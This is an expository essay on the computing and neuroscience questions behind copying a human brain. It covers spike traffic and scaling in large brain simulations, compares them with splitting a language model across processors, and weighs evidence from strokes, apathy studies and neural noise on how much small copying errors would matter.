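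One wire can carry these messages for many neurons in turn because neurons are slow. *A UDP Packet Format Establishing Adress Event Representation Communication* (2025) states that a biological axon can carry fewer than a thousand signals a second, while an electronic link can carry millions or billions. According to *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems*, a digital chip can send an event along a wire in less than a nanosecond, while the average neuron fires once every two seconds. At a nanosecond per event, one wire could ideally carry a billion events a second, which is the output of two billion neurons.

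Real wires fall short of that ideal, partly because messages collide when several neurons fire at the same instant. *Neuromorphic electronic circuits for building autonomous cognitive systems* (2014) describes circuits that determine which message goes first. Messages on an ordinary computer network can also arrive late or in the wrong order, so a model has to tolerate some delay and misordering.

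### Connections kept in memory

Each SpiNNaker node has 18 cores, its own memory and direct links to only six neighbouring nodes. Even so, a neuron on one node can send spikes to a neuron on any other. Suppose that neuron A connects to neurons X and Y, which are on two distant nodes:

1. When A fires, its core sends out a packet of 5 bytes. Four of them hold A's number and one holds control information.
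2. A router on the node looks up A's number in a table, which gives the link that the packet should take.
3. Other routers along the way do the same. Where the routes to X and Y part, a router copies the packet and sends one copy in each direction.
4. The core that runs X receives its copy, fetches A's connections from memory and adds the right amount to X's input. The core that runs Y does the same for Y.

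The packet does not identify X or Y, because the tables and the memory at the far end hold that information. The connection from A to X is therefore logical, and the builders can lay out the cables however suits them. Furber and colleagues call this "topological virtualization". Any neuron can go on any processor, although the machine works more efficiently if neighbouring neurons stay close together. A packet takes about 0.2 microseconds to travel between adjacent nodes, so a route of 500 nodes would take about a tenth of a millisecond. The designers consider delays well under a millisecond negligible, since biological neurons respond over milliseconds.

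Keeping connections in memory also answers part of Richard Jones's objection that a brain continually remodels its own wiring. On a machine like this, a new synapse is a new entry in memory and needs no new cable. The hardware doesn't solve the separate problem of working out which synapses should change, and when.

This flexibility uses a lot of memory. Furber and colleagues estimate that even the simplest description of a billion neurons with a thousand connections each takes more than 4 terabytes. Routing tables also take up memory. *From RISC-V Cores to Neuromorphic Arrays* (2025) reports that they occupy about a quarter of the total in NeuronFlow, another processor for brain-like networks.

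### How much traffic a brain makes

SpiNNaker's designers aimed to simulate one per cent of a human brain. By the standard figures, a whole brain has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. If these were spread evenly over 18,432 nodes, the number a Chinese team used for a simulation in 2026, each node would hold about 4.7 million neurons.

Suppose that every neuron fires once a second, and that its node wastefully sends a separate 5-byte message for each synapse. The traffic out of each node is

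$$\frac{10^{14}\ \text{synapses} \times 1\ \text{spike per second} \times 5\ \text{bytes}}{18{,}432\ \text{nodes}} \approx 27\ \text{GB per second}$$

Each node of the Chinese machine has network connections that can carry 200 GB a second, so this would use about 14 per cent of their capacity. (Four bytes can number only 4.3 billion neurons. Numbering 86 billion takes 37 bits, which leaves three of the packet's 40 bits for control.)

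A firing rate of once a second may be too low. *Communication Architecture Enabling 100x Accelerated Simulation of Biological Neural Networks* (Kauth, Stadtmann and colleagues, 2020) reports that the energy needed for firing limits the average rate in the cortex to about 7 spikes a second, give or take 2. At that rate the traffic rises to about 190 GB a second, or 95 per cent of capacity.

That leaves almost no margin, but there are better ways to send spikes. Kauth and colleagues compare three. Unicasting sends one message per synapse, broadcasting sends every spike to every node, and multicasting sends one message along a shared route and copies it only where the routes divide. For the example above, they come out roughly like this:

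| How a node sends its spikes | Traffic at 1 spike a second | Traffic at 7 spikes a second |
|---|---|---|
| One message per synapse | 27 GB/s | 190 GB/s |
| One message to every node | 430 GB/s | 3,000 GB/s |
| One message to each node with a target, if there are 100 of them | 2.3 GB/s | 16 GB/s |

The 100 nodes in the last row are an illustration, but the real number is probably well below the 1,160 synapses of an average neuron. At the density Kauth and colleagues use, 4.7 million neurons fill about 60 square millimetres of cortex. In their model of cortical wiring, 40 per cent of a neuron's targets lie within half a millimetre of it, so many spikes would never leave the node.

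The estimate understates the traffic because it uses a low count of synapses and ignores the extra bytes that networks add to each message. With ten times as many synapses, one message per synapse would overload the links even at one spike a second. Ethernet turns a 16-byte message into about 80 bytes, according to Kauth and colleagues. If each 5-byte message also took up about 80 bytes, the 27 GB would become about 430 GB, so a cluster has to bundle spikes together.

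Spike traffic also comes in bursts well above the average. Rhodes, Peres and colleagues (2019), in *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware*, counted the spikes in a model of one square millimetre of cortex, in steps of a tenth of a millisecond. Over one short stretch, excitatory neurons, which make their targets more likely to fire, produced an average of 17 spikes a step but 55 at the peak. A network built for the average would fall behind or lose spikes at such peaks. Some regions of the brain are also much busier than others, so a few nodes could be overloaded while others had spare capacity.

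If the traffic is too heavy, though, a simulation that doesn't have to run in real time can slow down. At a tenth of the brain's speed, it needs a tenth of the bandwidth.

### Two simulations at human scale

Researchers have run networks with as many neurons as a human brain. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, Lu, Du and colleagues (2024) simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors in 3,503 nodes. They based the layout on brain scans of one of the researchers. Simulating one second of brain activity took 65 seconds when neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 118.8 seconds when they fired 30 times a second. The firing rate more than quadrupled but the computing time less than doubled, so a good part of the computing time doesn't depend on the number of spikes.

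Lu and colleagues reduced the traffic by choosing carefully which neurons to put on which processor. This cut the heaviest load between processors by up to about half. They also divided the processors into groups. Processors within a group exchanged spikes directly, while a bridge forwarded spikes from one group to another.

They also tested whether the cluster delivered spikes correctly by placing a small test network inside the large one and comparing it with the same small network run on an ordinary processor. The spike times matched to the millisecond over one simulated second, so splitting the network over thousands of processors with shared links had not garbled the signals, at least in the part they checked.

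The Chinese team with 18,432 nodes simulated more synapses. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report simulating 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They also report how well the program scaled, meaning how much useful speed it gained from extra nodes, which engineers measure in two ways.

In *weak scaling*, the problem grows with the machine so that each node always has the same amount of work, and a perfectly scaling program takes the same time on any number of nodes. CerebroSim carried out 0.21 quadrillion arithmetic operations a second on 144 nodes. On a machine 128 times as large, perfect scaling would give about 26.9 quadrillion a second. The measured rate was 24.44 quadrillion, an efficiency of 91 per cent. Efficiency fell to 77 per cent when the time for starting up and finishing was included.

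*Strong scaling* means adding nodes to finish the same problem sooner. With four times as many nodes, 18,432 instead of 4,608, the whole-brain model would ideally have run four times as fast. CerebroSim ran it about 3.8 times as fast, an efficiency of 94 per cent. A half-brain model reached only 71 per cent on the full 18,432 nodes, because each node had too little computing left to do while it waited for messages.

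These figures are the best evidence so far that shared links don't stop a network of this size from running. If the links had been the bottleneck, quadrupling the number of nodes would have helped much less. But efficiency is measured against the same program's performance on fewer nodes, so a program can scale well and still be slow.

We don't know how slow CerebroSim is, because Feng and colleagues don't say how much brain time their weak-scaling runs covered. The main part of each run took between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds of computing. If that covered one second of brain time, the simulation ran almost 3,000 times slower than a brain. It would have had to cover about 45 seconds to match the 65-to-1 ratio of Lu and colleagues.

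Even a slowdown of 65 to 1 severely limits some uses. A simulated day would take more than two months, and a simulated year would take 65 years. *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* (Wang and Aimone, 2024) notes that many neurological conditions arise over weeks and months, and that the brain can take months to restructure its synapses, so researchers ideally need simulations that run much faster than real time.

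### Memory, small messages and waiting

Moving data to the right place slows these simulations down much more than arithmetic does. CerebroSim performs 24.44 quadrillion operations a second, only about one per cent of its nodes' peak rate.

Some of that effort goes into fetching data from memory. When a spike arrives, the program has to find the sending neuron's synapses and update each target, and the targets are scattered across memory. The processor does only one small sum for each item it fetches. Feng and colleagues tried fetching data well ahead of time, which helps many programs, but fetching too far ahead slowed this one down because so few synapses are active at any moment that most of the extra data was useless.

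The model also has to fit into memory, which is why the whole-brain version of CerebroSim needs at least 4,608 nodes. If memory use grew in proportion to the number of synapses, a brain with 1,000 trillion of them would need at least 46,000 nodes, about twice as many as LineShine has. Lu and colleagues say that limits on both memory access and communication kept their model to an average of at most about 1,000 synapses per neuron, although they accept that the real number can be as high as 10,000.

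Spikes are hard to send efficiently over a network because the messages are so small. In CerebroSim the average message was 357 bytes, enough for about 70 spikes of 5 bytes each. Network links typically reach full speed only with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Sent on their own, CerebroSim's messages would use only about 4.4 per cent of a link's capacity. Each node also runs 16 processes, and the average process has to send spikes to about 19,000 others.

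CerebroSim deals with this by combining messages. Every message follows a fixed route through a series of nodes, and messages going to the same next node travel in one larger packet. The receiving node unpacks it, keeps what it needs and repacks the rest.

It also uses the brain's own delays. A spike takes time to travel along an axon, and in CerebroSim the average delay is about 76 steps of the simulation. A spike with that delay doesn't have to reach the receiving node at once. The program first sends the spikes that are due immediately, then uses spare capacity to send later ones early while the processors compute the steps in between. The receiving node holds each early spike until its proper step, so the result doesn't change. Feng and colleagues found that the whole program ran 59 to 262 per cent faster with this system than with standard group messaging, in which every process has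 to sort through a mass of spikes it doesn't need.

The slowness of biological axons makes the brain easier to reproduce on a cluster, because the delays in the tissue give the processors time to exchange messages. Lu and colleagues couldn't use this method because they left synaptic delays out of their model.

Processors still spend some time waiting. In most simulators, every processor has to confirm that it has received all the spikes from one step before it begins the next, so one slow node can hold up thousands of others. In *OACM*, a paper from the same university, Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try letting processors run ahead. If a spike arrives late, the program returns the affected neurons to an earlier state, recalculates their activity and sends corrections for any spikes they fired by mistake. On a model of a marmoset's brain, using up to 174 nodes, this was up to 1.4 times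 as fast as the simulator they started from. The gain is modest, but the method shows that a cluster can get the right answer without always keeping all of its processors in step.

### Keeping up with a living brain

A copy that has to control a robot or talk to people can't run at one sixty-fifth of normal speed. Machines designed for brain models run faster, but so far only with much smaller networks.

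Rhodes and colleagues ran their simulation of a square millimetre of cortex, with 77,000 neurons and about 300 million synapses, on SpiNNaker in real time for 12 continuous hours. Ten seconds of brain activity took ten seconds to simulate. An earlier version on the same hardware had been 20 times slower than real time. The best published results for the same model at that point were three times slower than real time on a conventional supercomputer and two times slower on a graphics processor. Rhodes and colleagues reached real time by changing how the program divided its work among the cores, so much of the earlier delay came from software and not from the links.

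They expect real-time operation to continue as the networks grow, but a human brain has about a million times as many neurons as their model. Furber and colleagues' plan for a billion neurons also leaves little spare capacity on the links between the two halves of the machine. If every neuron in one half connects to something in the other, each of these links has to carry about 5 million packets a second, out of a maximum of 6 million.

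Delays matter more when a system runs faster than a brain. BrainScaleS-2, whose chips imitate neurons directly in their circuits, runs about 1,000 times faster than biology. EBRAINS's *Scaling up BrainScaleS-2* (2026) reports that a spike takes around one microsecond to travel between chips. On this system, a microsecond corresponds to a millisecond of brain time, slightly more than the average delay of the inhibitory connections in Rhodes and colleagues' model. The designers therefore have to account for a delay that would be imperceptible at normal speed. The new multi-chip system holds only about 12,000 neurons.

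Kauth and colleagues calculated what it would take to simulate a billion neurons at 100 times the speed of a brain. They wanted each step to cover a tenth of a millisecond of brain time, so the machine would have one microsecond to finish each step's computing and communication. In an ordinary grid, where nodes connect only to their neighbours, a signal on one of the brain's fast long-range fibres would have to cross at least 50 nodes in that time. That allows less than 20 nanoseconds per node, and they consider about 100 nanoseconds the practical minimum.

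They solved this by adding long-distance links, a little like those in the brain's white matter. In one design with four lengths of extra link, a signal had to cross only 2 nodes per step instead of 50, and the bandwidth each node needed fell from 10.6 to 1.3 trillion bits a second. They tested real links and simulated the rest, but did not build the machine. Their result suggests that the pattern of physical links greatly affects speed, even though it doesn't have to match the brain's wiring connection by connection.

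### Why a language model is easier to split

Large language models also run on many processors at once, and each of their units can have as many inputs as a neuron in the cortex. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model whose design is public, has 405 billion weights, adjustable numbers roughly comparable to synaptic strengths. At two bytes each, the weights fill 810 GB, so holding them takes at least eleven graphics processors with 80 GB of memory each.

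| | Inputs per unit |
|---|---|
| Human brain, average neuron | about 1,160 |
| Human cortex, average neuron | about 10,000, or 24,000 and more by some estimates |
| Llama 3.1 405B, a unit in the first stage of a feed-forward layer | 16,384 |

The comparison is rough, because a unit in a language model does much less than a neuron, but it shows that a large number of inputs per unit is not in itself a problem for networked processors. The brain has about 250 times as many synapses as the model has weights, so reproducing it would still be a much bigger job.

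The pattern of the connections also matters. All the units in that stage of a layer take their inputs from the same 16,384 numbers, so one processor can send the whole set to another in a single block of about 32,000 bytes. That is some 90 times the size of CerebroSim's average message and easily large enough to use a link efficiently. Each block's destination is also known in advance, but spikes come from a small and constantly changing selection of neurons, each with its own list of targets. Dense, regular connections are therefore much easier to handle on a cluster than sparse, irregular ones, which weakens the argument that the brain's density is the obstacle.

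### What the large simulations leave out

Both human-scale simulations use a very simple model neuron, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Incoming spikes push its voltage up or down, and the voltage leaks back towards a resting level. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. It has no branching dendrites and hardly any chemistry. A successful run on a cluster can't establish whether a faithful copy of the brain can leave out these details, because that depends on biology.

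Both Lu et al. and Feng et al. used scans to estimate how likely small blocks of tissue are to connect to each other. A computer then filled in the individual synapses at random, so those connections don't come from anyone's brain either. CerebroSim draws the strengths and delays of its synapses from a bell curve.

A simulator doesn't have to keep synapses in memory if it generates them at random. A computer makes its "random" numbers with a formula, so the same starting number always produces the same sequence. CerebroSim can therefore discard a neuron's list of synapses and generate an identical one when the neuron fires. In a test on 144 nodes, this method and a more compact index together reduced memory use to 21.8 per cent of the original.

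This method works because those synapses never change. In a living brain, a synapse's strength depends partly on what the person has learned, so no formula could produce it from a starting number. A copy of a particular person would have to store every strength that mattered and update it as the copy learned. Neither large simulation includes learning. Feng and colleagues say there isn't yet enough biological evidence to set it up across a whole brain. CerebroSim is therefore good evidence that a cluster can carry spikes between 86 billion neurons, but weaker evidence that it can hold a person's memories and keep updating them.

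No one has shown that either network can think. Lu and colleagues tried a task in which a volunteer rated pictures, and the ratings they predicted from the simulation had a correlation of 0.575 with the volunteer's own. But they worked out the simulation's visual input from the volunteer's brain scans instead of giving it the pictures, and they used a statistical model based on the same person's brain activity to turn the results into ratings. Of the four meanings of "reproduce", simulations like these come closest to the least demanding, which is brain-like activity.

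More detailed neurons take far more computing. In November 2025, the Allen Institute announced that it and Japanese researchers had simulated a whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. The simulation had almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and it divided each neuron into many compartments and tracked the flow of ions and the voltage in them. It used 145,728 nodes, according to Feng and colleagues, or roughly 60 neurons per node, compared with 4.7 million per node in CerebroSim. This comparison exaggerates how much more computing the detail requires, because the two machines differ and the mouse team may have used extra nodes for speed as well as for memory. Still, nobody has come close to simulating a human brain at that level of detail.

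More detailed neuron models could also change which part of the simulation is hardest. Wang and Aimone say that with simple neurons, communication between synapses quickly becomes a heavier load than updating the neurons. They suspect that once modellers add learning and realistic dendrites, updating the neurons may eventually become the heavier load. Arithmetic would then be the main limit, and a faster network between the processors wouldn't help much.

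## What brain injuries show about copying

A cluster that delivered every spike on time would still make a poor copy if small errors in its model produced a different person. The argument's second premise suggests that they would, because the failure of a few tiny blood vessels changes some patients' personalities.

### Small strokes that change people

A patient known as KD was 41 when strokes damaged the globus pallidus on both sides of his brain. The globus pallidus is part of the basal ganglia, groups of cells deep in the brain that help to select and start actions. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes an exuberant, outgoing man who recovered physically within days but became reserved. He said his friends thought he had become boring. He lost his job and didn't get round to claiming unemployment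 benefit. Though he had been a keen music listener, he never set up his music system after moving flat, and he spent most of the day waiting for his flatmates to come home and cook. His IQ was normal and he wasn't depressed.

Doctors call the severe form of this condition abulia, a loss of initiative, spontaneous thought and emotional response. Damage to the caudate nucleus, another part of the basal ganglia, can cause it. *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia* (1994) reviews 240 published cases, in which 28 per cent of patients with caudate lesions had abulia and 11 per cent lost their normal restraint. Damage to the neighbouring lentiform nucleus, which includes the globus pallidus, led to abulia in only 10 per cent but to involuntary muscle contractions in 49 per cent. Doctors are more likely to publish striking cases, so these percentages don't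 give the risk for an ordinary patient. Even among the published cases, most patients with caudate lesions had no reported abulia.

Strokes in the thalamus, which relays signals between the cortex and much of the rest of the brain, can have similar effects. According to *The thalamus and behavior* (Carrera and Bogousslavsky, 2006), a stroke near the midline of the thalamus often causes a loss of restraint and changes in personality, which doctors can mistake for a psychiatric illness. Carrera and Bogousslavsky warn that the data are sparse and come largely from isolated reports.

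A rare prospective study, *The acute behavioral syndrome of anterior thalamic infarction* (2000), followed 12 patients with a stroke at the front of the thalamus. At first they kept repeating themselves and mixed up separate activities, such as giving details of their lives in the middle of a calculation test. Their comprehension and reasoning were preserved. Most of their problems improved dramatically within a few months, but poor memory and apathy remained.

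Small injuries can have such large effects here because the caudate, globus pallidus and thalamus are part of loops that start and end in the frontal cortex. Grunsfeld and Login (2006), in *Abulia following penetrating brain injury during endoscopic sinus surgery*, describe a woman who developed abulia after sinus surgery accidentally damaged her right basal ganglia. They conclude that a break anywhere in one of these loops can cause abulia, even if the frontal cortex is intact. The changes therefore show how much some behaviour depends on particular circuits, a narrower claim than that everything in the brain depends on everything else.

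The link between the site of an injury and its effect on character is also fairly loose. *Voxel-Based Analysis of Fractional Anisotropy in Post-Stroke Apathy* compared 31 apathetic stroke patients with 23 others and found no significant difference in how often strokes had damaged any of 16 brain regions. The study was probably too small to rule one out, since 15 of the apathetic patients but only 6 of the others had damage in the left basal ganglia. For head injuries, *Personality change after traumatic brain injury* found poor evidence that particular kinds of damage reliably produce particular changes in personality.

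KD's response to treatment suggests that his old character had not been destroyed. Adam and colleagues tested him with a game in which he watched a traffic light and earned more money the sooner he looked at a target after it turned green. He paid a small fine if he looked too soon. Healthy volunteers risked moving early 42 per cent of the time, but KD only 8 per cent. Levodopa, which raises the level of the neurotransmitter dopamine, made him much more willing to anticipate the light. The effect largely disappeared when he stopped taking it. On a second drug, which acts directly on dopamine receptors, he earned as much as the best healthy volunteer. He also talked more freely, took an interest in events and found a job.

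KD is only one patient, but if his recovery is typical, a small injury can change someone's personality by disturbing a setting the rest of the brain depends on. A copy with the wrong dopamine level might be just as unlike the original. It might also be correctable in the same way, without rebuilding any of the person's memories.

### Apathy and the brain's long fibres

Small vessel disease provides better statistics than single cases because it is common, so researchers can study hundreds of patients together. It injures the long-range fibres that make up the brain's white matter, and patients often become apathetic. In *Apathy is associated with large-scale white matter network disruption*, Tay, Tuladhar and colleagues (2019) asked whether the fibre damage explains the apathy.

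They scanned 331 patients and divided each brain's grey matter, where most of the neurons' cell bodies lie, into 90 regions. By measuring how water moves through the tissue, they estimated which regions the white matter still connected. They then calculated each network's global efficiency, which is high when signals can get from any region to any other by a short route. In its simplest form the measure is

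$$E = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{1}{d_{ij}}$$

where N is the number of regions and d is the number of steps on the shortest route between two of them. A pair with no route between them adds nothing.

Patients with more white matter damage tended to be more apathetic, with a standardised coefficient of 0.233 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). When Tay and colleagues controlled for network efficiency, this coefficient fell to 0.082, which they could not distinguish from zero, and the coefficient for the number of small strokes fell from 0.176 to 0.077. When they controlled for the lesions instead, the relationship between efficiency and apathy kept most of its strength. We would expect this pattern if lesions cause apathy mainly by disrupting the network.

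Hollocks, Lawrence and colleagues (2015) also linked white matter damage to apathy, but not to depression, in *Differential relationships between apathy and depression with white matter microstructural changes*. In *Apathy in small vessel cerebrovascular disease*, 82 patients decided whether to squeeze a hand grip for money. Apathetic patients accepted fewer offers and were deterred by both low rewards and hard squeezes. The review *The anatomy of apathy* identifies some of the damaged pathways, including fibres serving the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes.

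But the effect is modest. The coefficient linking efficiency to apathy, −0.304, corresponds to roughly 9 per cent of the variation between patients. Only 58 of the 331 patients, all of whom had diseased small vessels, were apathetic by the usual cut-off. The 26 with apathy alone had less efficient networks than everyone else, but the 32 with both apathy and depression did not differ from patients with neither. Damage to long fibres is probably one cause of apathy among several. And because Tay and colleagues measured everything at one time, they couldn't show that the damage came before the apathy.

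### Why the place matters more than the size

The largest study of where strokes do harm, *Strategic infarct locations for post-stroke cognitive impairment* (Weaver, Kuijf and colleagues, 2021), concerns thinking rather than personality. It pooled data on 2,950 patients from 12 groups in several countries. An infarct is tissue that dies when a stroke cuts off its blood. For each point in the brain, the researchers calculated how much an infarct there raised the odds of cognitive impairment. At some points in the left frontal and temporal lobes, the left thalamus and the right parietal lobe, the odds rose more than twentyfold. Physician's Weekly quotes the researchers as saying that at least 80 per cent of patients with infarcts in these regions were impaired, compared with about 44 per cent of all patients.

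Weaver and colleagues then gave each patient a score from 1 to 5 based only on where the infarct lay. This score predicted impairment about as well as a model that also included the infarct's volume and the patient's age, sex, education and history of stroke.

The definition of impairment was broad: a patient qualified by scoring in the lowest 5 per cent of the healthy population in any one area of thinking. With six independent areas, about a quarter of healthy people would qualify by chance (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26), though the true figure would be lower because real test scores are correlated. The definition probably inflates the total number of impaired patients, but it wouldn't by itself make damage to the left thalamus look more harmful than damage elsewhere.

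Biesbroek, Weaver and colleagues (2022), in *Network impact score is an independent predictor of post-stroke cognitive impairment*, tried to explain why some places matter more. They used 2,341 of the same patients and a map of the connections between 90 regions in healthy brains. For each region they knew its betweenness centrality, which measures how many of the shortest routes between other regions pass through it. Regions with a high value are called hubs. They scored each patient as follows:

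$$\text{score} = \log\left(\max_i \; (p_i \times b_i)\right)$$

Here p is the proportion of region i that the infarct destroyed, and b is the region's centrality. Destroying a tenth of a region with a centrality of 40 gives 4 before taking the logarithm, while destroying half of a region with a centrality of 5 gives 2.5.

After adjustment for volume, age and other factors, each extra point on this score raised the odds of impairment by 27 per cent, while each extra 10 millilitres of infarct raised them by 10 per cent. Volume still mattered, but less than the stroke's position in the network, since one point on the score raised the odds about as much as 25 millilitres of dead tissue, nearly seven times the median infarct in the study.

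The score didn't predict who would recover. It also covers only grey matter, so Biesbroek and colleagues had to leave out patients whose strokes affected only white matter, where small vessel disease does much of its harm. *Lesion Network Mapping of Acute Neurological Deficits and Its Prognostic Value* used a different kind of network analysis on 545 patients and found that each of seven kinds of symptom was associated with damage to the relevant network, but the effects were small to moderate.

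An invented network of eleven regions shows why the position of a lesion can matter so much. Ten of the regions form two groups of five. Every region has a link to the others in its own group and to the eleventh region, the hub, but there are no direct links between the groups. The global efficiency formula gives these results:

| Change to the network | Global efficiency |
|---|---|
| None | 0.77 |
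| One ordinary region removed | 0.78 |
| The hub removed | 0.44 |
| Every link too strong or too weak by up to 10 per cent | between 0.70 and 0.85 |

Removing an ordinary region barely affects how well the others can reach each other. The average rises slightly because it covers only the remaining regions. Removing the hub destroys the same amount of "tissue" but cuts every route between the two groups. Random errors in all the links can't do as much harm, even in the worst case, when every error points the same way. If the errors were independent, most would cancel and the result would stay close to 0.77.

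Larger models behave similarly. In 2000 the physicists Réka Albert, Hawoong Jeong and Albert-László Barabási studied networks in which a few nodes, called hubs, have very many links. Removing 5 per cent of the nodes at random barely changed the average distance between the rest, while removing the most connected 5 per cent doubled it. In 2006 Sophie Achard and colleagues found that a network built from human brain scans withstood random removal about as well as a network of this kind, and the loss of its hubs better. When Jeffrey Alstott and colleagues simulated lesions in a model of the human brain in 2009, damage near the midline of the cortex disturbed activity widely, while damage to areas for basic sensation or movement had more local effects.

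Damage from small vessel disease is also concentrated, mostly in the deep parts of the brain, where many long fibres and several frontal loops run close together. The strokes it causes therefore make the brain look more fragile than the same amount of damage in random places would.

### Injuries that leave people much the same

Many people have small strokes without knowing it. Fanning, Wong and Fraser (2014), in *The epidemiology of silent brain infarction*, collected 27 studies of the general population and of people attending routine health checks. Most studies found silent infarcts in 10 to 20 per cent of the people they scanned. In a Rotterdam study, the proportion rose from 8 per cent of people in their early sixties to 35 per cent of those over 80. *Neuroimaging of Cerebral Small Vessel Disease and Age-Related Cognitive Changes* reports that 202 of the 217 people with silent infarcts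 in the Rotterdam study had lacunar infarcts, which are small strokes deep in the brain and the kind that the fragility premise is about.

"Silent" means only that nobody noticed a stroke. Fanning and colleagues report that these infarcts are linked to subtle neurological problems, poorer thinking and psychiatric disorders, and note a proposal to call them "covert" instead. *High frequency of silent brain infarcts associated with cognitive deficits* found silent lesions in 57 of 250 people. Their estimated IQ did not differ from the others', but, as the title indicates, they had some cognitive deficits. A family might also put a slight loss of interest down to age. Still, if every small stroke changed a person as much as KD's did, a third of people over 80 would have changed so much that their relatives could hardly have missed it.

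A much larger injury can also leave a person recognisable. In a hemispherectomy, surgeons remove or disconnect one half of the cerebrum, usually to stop severe epilepsy in a child. In 1997, Eileen Vining and colleagues at Johns Hopkins reported on 58 such children and wrote that they were "awed" by how well memory, personality and sense of humour seemed to survive, whichever half they had removed. A later study of 71 children from the same hospital found that scores on cognitive tests typically changed little after surgery. The children usually do have a weak hand on the side opposite the surgery and can't see half of their visual field.

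Hemispherectomy is weaker evidence of redundancy than it first appears. The half that surgeons remove is already diseased, often since birth, and the healthy half may have taken over many of its functions. A child's brain also reorganises far more easily than an adult's. An adult who suddenly loses much of a healthy left hemisphere to a stroke usually has lasting trouble with language. So the operation shows that half a brain can support a mind and a stable character, but not that a scanner could miss half of an adult's brain without harming the copy.

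In *profound hypothermia and circulatory arrest*, surgeons cool a patient to about 10°C and stop the heart so that they can operate on a dangerous blood vessel in the brain. Hayworth (2010), in *Killed by bad philosophy*, writes that signalling between neurons stops for up to an hour, and that hundreds of reports describe patients leading high-functioning lives afterwards. He is arguing for preserving brains for later uploading, and reports of good outcomes aren't careful comparisons of personality before and after. The operation also carries a risk of brain injury. But if patients wake with their memories and character, neither can depend on keeping a particular pattern of spikes going.

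A person can survive an hour in which cooling has stopped the brain's activity, so a copy wouldn't have to capture its exact activity at the moment of scanning. This doesn't show that a map of the connections would be enough, because cooling leaves synapses, proteins and most other molecules roughly where they were, and any of them could be what preserves the person.

### Noise in neurons and small circuits

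Brains also tolerate constant small disturbances. Hsi-Ping Wang and colleagues at the Salk Institute combined recordings from living animals with a simulation of neurons in a cat's visual cortex, according to an article in Communications of the ACM. Neurons fired most reliably when about 30 inputs arrived almost together. They were much less reliable with fewer than 20, and more than 40 brought no further gain. A neuron with 40 such inputs could therefore lose several of them with little effect. The computer scientist Jim Bednar says in the same article that a brain can't be too sensitive to single neurons, because "neurons die all the time".

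Yet a single spike can have surprisingly wide effects. In 2010 Michael London and colleagues published *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding in cortex*, based on recordings from the part of a rat's cortex that responds to its whiskers. They measured how much a small extra input raised a neuron's chance of firing, then allowed for the number of neurons that each one contacts. They estimated that one extra spike produces about 28 more in the neurons that receive it. If a neuron contacts 1,500 others, each needs only about a 2 per cent chance of responding:

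$$1{,}500 \times 0.019 \approx 28$$

Each of those 28 spikes can affect other neurons, so the exact pattern of firing soon becomes quite different. Activity doesn't grow out of control, because some of the extra spikes come from inhibitory neurons, which prevent others from firing.

London and colleagues concluded from this that the cortex probably relies mainly on how often neurons fire, which is much less sensitive to single spikes than their exact timing is. Real brains contain stray spikes all the time, and these must make the voltage in each neuron wander by roughly 2 to 4.5 millivolts, unrelated to anything the animal senses. An animal that relied on the exact timing of every spike could hardly function. The finding therefore gives less support than it first seems to Timothy B. Lee's worry that small errors will snowball, as they do in a weather forecast.

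Averaging is a simple way to make something reliable out of noisy parts. If N neurons carry the same signal and each has an independent error of typical size σ, the error in their average is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

If 10,000 neurons each have an independent error of 20 per cent, their average is off by about 0.2 per cent. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that all the neurons share, so if a model makes every neuron 20 per cent too excitable, the average excitability is 20 per cent too high however many neurons there are.

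London's result therefore sets a tolerance for errors that vary from moment to moment. It is less useful for lasting errors in synaptic strength, because those could shift the averages. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder studied errors of that kind in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004). They used three model cells to simulate a circuit that drives a rhythm in the stomachs of lobsters and crabs, and ran more than 20 million versions with different synaptic strengths and cell properties. About a fifth produced a rhythm of the right general kind, and about 2 per cent fell within the range measured in real lobsters. Some of these successful versions had very different settings but almost indistinguishable output.

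A modeller could reproduce the rhythm of such a circuit without getting every value right. But the values can't be arbitrary, since about four-fifths of the versions failed. The combination seems to be what matters, because one strong current may make up for another weak one. Earlier work from Marder's laboratory had shown that averaging the settings of several working model neurons can produce one that doesn't work. Modellers who fill the gaps in a scan with average values could therefore end up with a model that fails.

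Circuits that behave alike in ordinary conditions can also behave differently under stress. When Marder's group heated the crab's circuit in later experiments, the rhythm persisted over a wide range of temperatures, then broke down in different ways in different animals. A copied brain could likewise pass for the original on a normal day and react quite differently to exhaustion or grief. A person's memories are also unique, unlike the stomach rhythm that every healthy lobster shares. The finding that many settings can produce the same rhythm is therefore more encouraging for building a working mind of some kind than for reproducing a particular one.

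### Why damage is a poor guide to copying error

A stroke that looks tiny on a scan changes a brain far more than a small copying error would. A lesion one centimetre across has a volume of about half a millilitre and can contain millions of neurons. The stroke kills all of them, along with their synapses and any fibres passing through. A model in which every synapse was 5 per cent too strong or too weak would contain far more errors, but nothing would be missing, and many of the errors would cancel. The experiments on noise and small circuits are better evidence than strokes of how well a brain would tolerate such errors, and their results are mostly encouraging.

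Some copying errors are more like injuries, though. If a program that traces fibres through a scan loses track of an axon, the model loses every connection beyond that point. If this happened often in the long fibres that Tay and colleagues studied, the copy might well be apathetic. A model that left out a whole chemical signal would have the same error everywhere, and averaging wouldn't reduce it. Robin Hanson points out that people can still work while on moderate doses of drugs, which is somewhat reassuring about this kind of error, but KD's response to dopamine drugs shows that a shift in one chemical system can also change how a person lives.

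A language model can be easy to copy even if a small change can ruin it. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Mengxia Yu and colleagues found that deleting just one of the roughly 7 billion weights in Llama-7B, a language model from 2023, stopped it from producing sensible text and reduced its answers on standard tests to guesswork. Deleting some 7,000 other unusually large weights instead lowered its scores by a few percentage points at most.

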